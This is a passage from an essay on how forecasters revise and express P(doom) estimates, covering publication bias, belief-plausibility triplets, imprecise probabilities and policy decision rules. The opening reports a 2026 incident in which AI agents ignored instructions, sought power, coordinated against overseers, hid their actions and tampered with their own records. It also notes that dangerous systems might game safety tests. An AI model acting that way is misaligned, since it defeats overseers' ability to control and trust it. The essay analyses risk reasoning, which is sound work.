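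Cotra gives no P(doom), but she says the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The incident is evidence about the technology, specifically about whether systems in use will pursue aims nobody gave them, cooperate against their overseers and hide what they are doing. Someone using Carlsmith's model might respond by raising the third premise from 40% to 60% and the fourth from 65% to 75%, which would raise the total from 5.1% to 8.9% without any change in politics.

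Even so, people disagreed about whether the incident should raise or lower estimates of AI risk. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (July 2026) gives one reason for worry and two for reassurance. The attack came sooner and was more dramatic than expected, but the defence seems to have worked, despite using Chinese technology that the post calls inferior, and apparently nobody was hurt. The post complains that few people were considering the two reassuring facts. They deserve some weight, though I would give little to the absence of injuries. Agents trying to cheat on a test have no reason to hurt anyone, so we would expect a first incident like this one to be harmless whether or not later systems will be dangerous. The post also appeared before the August report showed that agents had been tampering with their own records.

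The economist Joshua Gans had been an optimist, and had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. *It's worse* (Gans, 2026), written after he read the investigators' report, says that the evidence had arrived and that he was obliged to update, though it gives no probability. His change is more convincing than most because he had said in advance what evidence would count, which made it harder to choose evidence later to suit his mood.

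The most candid account is by a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who works for an AI safety organisation. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, they recall a P(doom) of 5–15%, held "in a kind of emotional vibes way". They now think that a serious loss of control is the default unless society responds, and give three kinds of reason:

- The agents ignored explicit instructions and looked for ways to gain more power, which made instrumental convergence seem real rather than theoretical.
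- OpenAI seemed not to know what was going on, and disclosed it only when others forced it to.
- Dangerous systems might arrive within two years, perhaps too soon for laws to catch up.

All three pass the test because they concern the technology, the companies and the chance of governing them in time. The writer also separates the risk without a response from the overall risk, and thinks it more likely than not that something will push the world off its present path. But they say they find it hard not to bend facts to fit a gut feeling, and that the incident was vivid enough to remove an emotional barrier. They had already found the argument for doom intellectually convincing in 2022. Their estimate may therefore have changed partly because they began to feel the force of an argument they had already accepted, which isn't a reason for anyone else to change their estimate.

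The attention that followed in September was not evidence that AI had become more dangerous. If anything, it should have lowered estimates slightly, because frightened voters make regulation more likely. Some of the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had lowered their estimates for this reason. A person who had read the investigators' report in August and became much more frightened on 9 September was probably reacting to other people's fear. But someone who first learned of the Hugging Face attack from Coxon's post had good reason to become more worried that day.

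### Who reports a change, and why

Published changes of mind are a biased sample. People whose estimates stay the same rarely write an essay about it, although one member of the 2016 discussion said that Trump's election had not significantly influenced their beliefs. Suppose that after some event, 100 people out of 1,000 raise their P(doom) by five percentage points and 100 lower it by five, so the average doesn't change. If half of those who raised their estimate write about it but only a tenth of those who lowered it do, readers will see 50 essays reporting a rise and ten reporting a fall.

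Young's experience suggests that audiences can add to this effect. His post had a neutral score on LessWrong after four votes, and one reader told him that estimates based on vibes were "polluting the community epistemics". Another reader, who disagreed with most of his reasoning, thought people had really downvoted the post because it went against the community's opinion. The complaint about vibes was fair, but it would apply equally to a post that moved from 1% to 5% in half an hour. If members punish posts like Young's but excuse posts that raise an estimate just as casually, the published estimates will drift upwards even if nobody's beliefs change.

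The reasons people give for changing their estimates may also not be the real causes. Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who wrote a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that our desires influence our predictions. The Americans whom Fischhoff's team followed after September 2001 didn't notice that their judgments of terrorism had changed, so we can't expect a blogger to know exactly why their P(doom) went from 5% to 1%.

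We can partly check a stated reason for an estimate by seeing whether the estimate changes when the reason no longer applies. If Musk's recklessness explains Marcus's 3%, the figure should fall if Musk loses control of xAI or the company adopts proper safety tests. Young listed later dates for AGI first among his reasons for optimism. A year later, Hubinger wrote that AI was improving itself faster than Anthropic had expected. If the later dates lowered Young's estimate, it should by now have risen part of the way back to 5%.

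## Ranges in place of a single number, and decisions under ignorance

A range is more honest than a single number when the evidence doesn't favor one number, but it also makes a change of mind harder to see. If Nathan Young had given his P(doom) as "between 1% and 10%" instead of 5%, he could have given the same answer after he changed his mind. And a government that must pass or reject a law still has to turn the range into a decision.

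### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

One proposal is to keep the probability and add two other figures. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains them with the example of a die. You are about to roll it, but you have seen only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank.

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6.
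- *Plausibility* is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- For the *probability*, you might reason that one in three of the sides you have seen has a star, and say 1/3.

Lohn records this as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The three add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and

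Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

With ordinary probabilities, being 1/6 sure of a star means being 5/6 sure of no star, but here the three unseen sides count toward neither. Similarly, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, you have an 80% Belief in his guilt, but the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence that Mustard is innocent.

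Two experts can therefore give the same P(doom) and mean very different things.

| | Expert with no ignorance | Expert with great ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
| Belief in catastrophe | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility of catastrophe | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

An expert with great ignorance has almost no evidence either way, so more research could move their estimate almost anywhere. A minister would gain nothing by paying for that research if the expert had no ignorance and thought of the future as the roll of a die with known odds.

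The same arithmetic applies to the sceptics and concerned experts who argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023. Lohn shows that their estimates of 0.1% and 25% are consistent with an identical Belief of 0.05%. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much is unknown. Lohn doubts that this fully explains the gap, because the concerned experts also pointed to evidence that the sceptics found weak.

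Oddly, the formula for the probability ignores ignorance. The expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gets 25% only because the tiny amount of evidence they have runs three to one against catastrophe. An expert with a tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe and none against it would get 100%. If we instead split the first expert's ignorance equally between the two outcomes, their probability is 49.9%.

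The figure for ignorance, 0.996, is also as hard to justify as any P(doom), because nobody can count the possible outcomes of AI the way they can count the unseen sides of a die. Lohn accepts that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have had less practice with Belief than with probability.

Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the combined estimate depends on what each meant by the remaining 85% or 80%, and on the method used.

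| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Method | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

If neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, both rules start by multiplying the experts' probabilities. This gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is why two people who each doubt a catastrophe produce a combined figure lower than either of theirs.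 Logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average, suits experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, which seems closer to the situation in AI.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will be harmless and 1% certain that it will kill everyone, while another is 99% certain that it will permanently disempower people who survive and 1% certain that it will kill everyone. Extinction is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. This example is adapted from one by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Lohn calls such results an important shortcoming.

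The practical advice doesn't depend on this mathematics. Lohn wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help policymakers even without numbers.

### A range of probabilities

Philosophers more often represent ignorance with an *imprecise probability*, a set of ordinary probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. If your P(doom) is 1% to 20%, the members' estimates span that range. Each member updates by Bayes' rule, and you hold a firm opinion only where they all agree.

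Some ordinary choices make sense only if probabilities can be ranges. Suppose an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. Both make sense for someone who gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3 and dislikes bets with unknown odds.

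The best-known objection is that people who use ranges of probabilities can turn down free money. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You might put the chance that the next object is toothpaste at 10% to 80%. Someone then tells you about two bets on the next object, and offers them to you one right after the other.

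| | Toothpaste | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But with your range, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. It seems reasonable to refuse A and then to refuse B, even though taking both would have earned you a certain $5. A cabinet could make the same mistake by rejecting a safety programme because AI may be harmless, then rejecting a plan to use AI in hospitals because AI may be dangerous, when doing both would have left the country better off whether or not AI is dangerous.

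You could avoid this by always acting on the middle of your range, 45%. But then you would value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, and Elga asks what purpose the range would serve. You could instead make it a rule to accept B if you have refused A. Elga objects that B pays the same to someone who never heard of A, so it is strange that you must accept it when they may refuse.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with a range can make reasonable series of choices. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that one rule escapes the argument, namely choosing the option with the best expected value on the least favourable probability in your range. If you follow this rule and look ahead, you will see that refusing A would lead you to refuse B and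 end up with nothing. Accepting A would lead you to accept B as well to make sure of the $5, so you take both. However, the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

New evidence can be unwelcome because it can make a range wider, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose you give a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and you are about to see whether it gets a perfect score on a safety test. Safe systems do so half the time. You don't know how often dangerous ones do, because some would recognise the test and behave well, so you put the chance anywhere from 10% to 100%. Whichever result you see, Bayes' rule turns your 10% into a range, from 2% to 18% if the score is perfect and from 0% to 17% if it isn't.

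The philosopher Roger White has an example that seems even stranger. Suppose there is a claim you know nothing about. Somebody writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints over the heads and tails. They toss the coin and the claim lands face up. Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now it should equal your credence in the claim, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The same range would have resulted if the denial had landed face up. White argues that if you know before the toss that you will have no idea afterwards whether the coin landed heads, you should already have no idea whether it will.

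The usual reply is that no member of the committee has made a mistake. In the safety test, each member makes a different assumption about dangerous systems, but each member's two possible later credences still average 10%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. The members agreed at first only because their different assumptions did not yet affect their credences. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so giving up ranges wouldn't prevent them.

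Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines the opposite problem, which affects very wide ranges. Someone who starts with a range of 0% to 100% will stay there whatever they learn, because the range always includes starting estimates too close to 0% or 100% for the evidence to move them much. A range of 1% to 20% does respond. Evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would shift it to about 3% to 43%. But a critic can ask why the range started at 1% to 20% rather than 0.1% to 30%, which is the same complaint people make about single numbers.

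Forecasters also cannot easily build a track record with ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no single-number score for a range can reward honesty as strictly as the Brier and logarithmic scores do for single probabilities.

### Does a range resist a change of mood?

A range should be harder to move than a single number if each end has a stated reason. Suppose someone sets the low end at 1%, the superforecasters' estimate assuming AGI would exist by 2070, and the high end at 20%, the concerned experts' final median in 2023. A frightening election gives them no reason to change either figure, and if they change one anyway, others can ask why.

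Mood can still affect which end of a range people act on. A minister who gives a range of 1% to 20%, but thinks of the 20% after a bad week and the 1% after a good one, will support a law in March and oppose it in June. The test for excess movement can't detect this, because the stated range stays the same.

Several experiments suggest that this danger is real, although none concerned AI risk. *Stretching the Truth* reports four experiments on people who passed on uncertain information when they had a motive to shade it. Vaguer information gave them more room to stretch it, though they didn't simply say whatever suited them. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found that readers' motives and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought most likely, even after allowing for their skill with numbers. The effect shrank when the researchers made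 the correct interpretation clear. A forecaster who publishes "1% to 20%" should therefore say whether the middle is more likely than the ends.

Admitting uncertainty may also encourage people to judge by their feelings. In six studies, Faraji-Rad and Pham found that people who felt uncertain relied more on emotion.

Forecasters have a reason to prefer ranges whether or not ranges improve decisions. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) gave people mock intelligence reports. In hindsight, readers tended to blame a forecaster less, and find the source more credible, if the forecast had been a range. In one of the studies, readers found a single number more useful than a range when the probability was low, as most estimates of P(doom) are.

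### Must a government be able to justify the number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base burdensome policies on P(doom) at all. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. When the state does impose a burden, it owes the public an explanation, and a better one if the burden is heavy or falls mainly on a few people. For example, if it banned the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, it would owe an explanation to the companies and researchers who would lose by the ban.

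The argument also depends on the claim that a probability explains nothing by itself. A minister who says "experts put the risk at 10%" must be able to explain where the 10% came from, but for extinction from AI, past cases, theory and forecasters' records don't provide a basis for the number. So the 10% can't justify the ban. The ban may still be right, but its supporters need other reasons for it.

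Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics forecasting extinction or to companies using those forecasts. They also think governments can use forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, where forecasters can build a track record and less is at stake.

One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to *increase* existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. They had already argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a reasonable default when the people who take a risk are the ones it would harm. It is less convincing when a company's mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk, since those people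 could also reasonably reject the belief that the company's system is safe.

Anyone who refuses to put a number on the risk still makes a judgment about it, as a parliament does when it calls the probability unknowable and then rejects a safety law. Narayanan and Kapoor reveal their judgment when they discuss Lina Khan's optimistic estimate of 15%. They say it is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which puts their own limit at around 0.015%. That limit is specific enough to dispute, unlike the claim that the risk is "speculative."

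Vague words can mislead decision-makers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant that the chance was not very good, but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tell this story and measure how much information people lose by being vague. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world politics between 2011 and 2015, and rounded each one to the middle of a broad category. Using two categories corresponds roughly to saying only "likely" or "unlikely", and using three corresponds to low, medium or high confidence. The table shows how much the rounding worsened the average Brier score.

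| Number of categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 562% |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. But the best forecasters did lose the most accuracy, and even people who worked alone and without training lost some. So in forecasts about ordinary geopolitics, distinguishing 60% from 70% isn't false precision.

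The result offers much less support for a P(doom) of 3%. Among forecasts of 14% or lower, rounding into seven categories improved the median Brier score for forecasters as a whole by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. Only the superforecasters could reliably tell one small probability from another. The forecasts also concerned questions that would be settled in 76 days on average, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. They have refuted the general claim that numbers add nothing to expert judgment, but not the narrower claim that nobody has yet justified a number for extinction.

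### When the number changes the decision

Many decisions don't require a precise number. Count an existential catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units. The net benefit of a measure is then

1,000 × risk × share of the risk it removes − cost.

The table applies this to four measures with invented costs and effects.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 20% | Worth doing above |
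|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better computer security | −1 | 2% | +1.2 | +5 | any risk |
| Safety tests before release | 0.2 | 10% | +0.8 | +19.8 | 0.2% |
| Ten-year pause | 30 | 50% | −25 | +70 | 6% |
| Permanent ban | 300 | 90% | −291 | −120 | 33% |

(Security has a negative cost because it prevents enough ordinary crime to more than pay for itself.)

Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should agree to improve security, require the tests and reject the ban. Their disagreement matters only for the pause, and to decide on that they need only settle whether the risk is above 6%.

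The other columns can matter more than the risk. Some people count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss. If that raises the loss from 1,000 units to a million, even the permanent ban is worth having at any risk above 0.03%, so a government that accepts this reasoning would again make the same choice at 1% and at 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is.

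The share of the risk that a measure removes may be the least well-supported figure. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that companies already try to make their products do what customers want, so it is hard to say what the risk would be if nobody did anything. A pause could also raise the risk, perhaps by handing the lead to a less careful country. If it raised the risk by a tenth, its net benefit would be −31 at a risk of 1% and −50 at 20%, so a higher P(doom) would be a reason to oppose it. People who argue about a pause may therefore do better to compare their estimates of its effect on the risk than their P(doom)s.

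### Ways to decide with a range

Suppose a government accepts the figures in the table, puts the probability at 1% to 20%, and can adopt only one measure unless its decision rule allows more. Its choice depends on which rule it follows.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest expected value, with equal weight on 1% and 20% | Ten-year pause |
| Highest expected value, with 90% of the weight on 1% | Safety tests |
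| Precaution: best result if the risk is at the top of the range | Ten-year pause |
| Adopt whatever helps at both ends of the range | Security and safety tests |

An expected value calculation requires a single probability, so someone has to choose how to weight the estimates in the range. Equal weights give a risk of 10.5%, which is above the 6% threshold, while the other weights give 2.9%, which is below it. The range itself gives no basis for choosing the weights.

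*Precaution*, in this form, is the rule that Elga's argument did not apply to. It doesn't use the weights, but it depends entirely on the top of the range. If the top were 5%, the rule would favour the tests, and if it were above about 68%, it would favour the permanent ban. An expert with a Belief of only 0.1% but a Plausibility of 99.7% could lead a cautious government to ban the technology forever. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy. A government that uses this rule should be strict about what can raise the top of its range, since one alarming scenario may be enough to raise it.

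Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Better security meets that standard, because it would be worth having even if AI posed no existential danger. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways thought such policies should also work well if the risk is high, which is much harder to achieve. If the risk is 20%, the tests reduce it only to 18% and security only to 19.6%, so a policy can help at every point in the range and still be far from enough at the high end.

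None of these rules works well in every case. In a thesis, Bradley applied several of them to climate policy and reached largely negative conclusions, finding that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

A government can sometimes do better by preparing now and deciding later. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and evidence will show which before it is too late. Suppose the government spends one unit on the ability to impose a pause quickly, for instance by tracking where the most powerful computer chips are. It then pauses only if the risk is 20%, for an expected benefit of 0.5 × 70 − 1 = 34, compared with 22.5 for pausing immediately.

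But if the evidence doesn't come in time and the government never pauses, it will have spent its one unit for nothing. On these figures, waiting is better than pausing now only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 67%. Two ministers with the same range for P(doom) could disagree about a pause because one expects smaller accidents to come first and the other expects the first serious failure to be the catastrophe itself.
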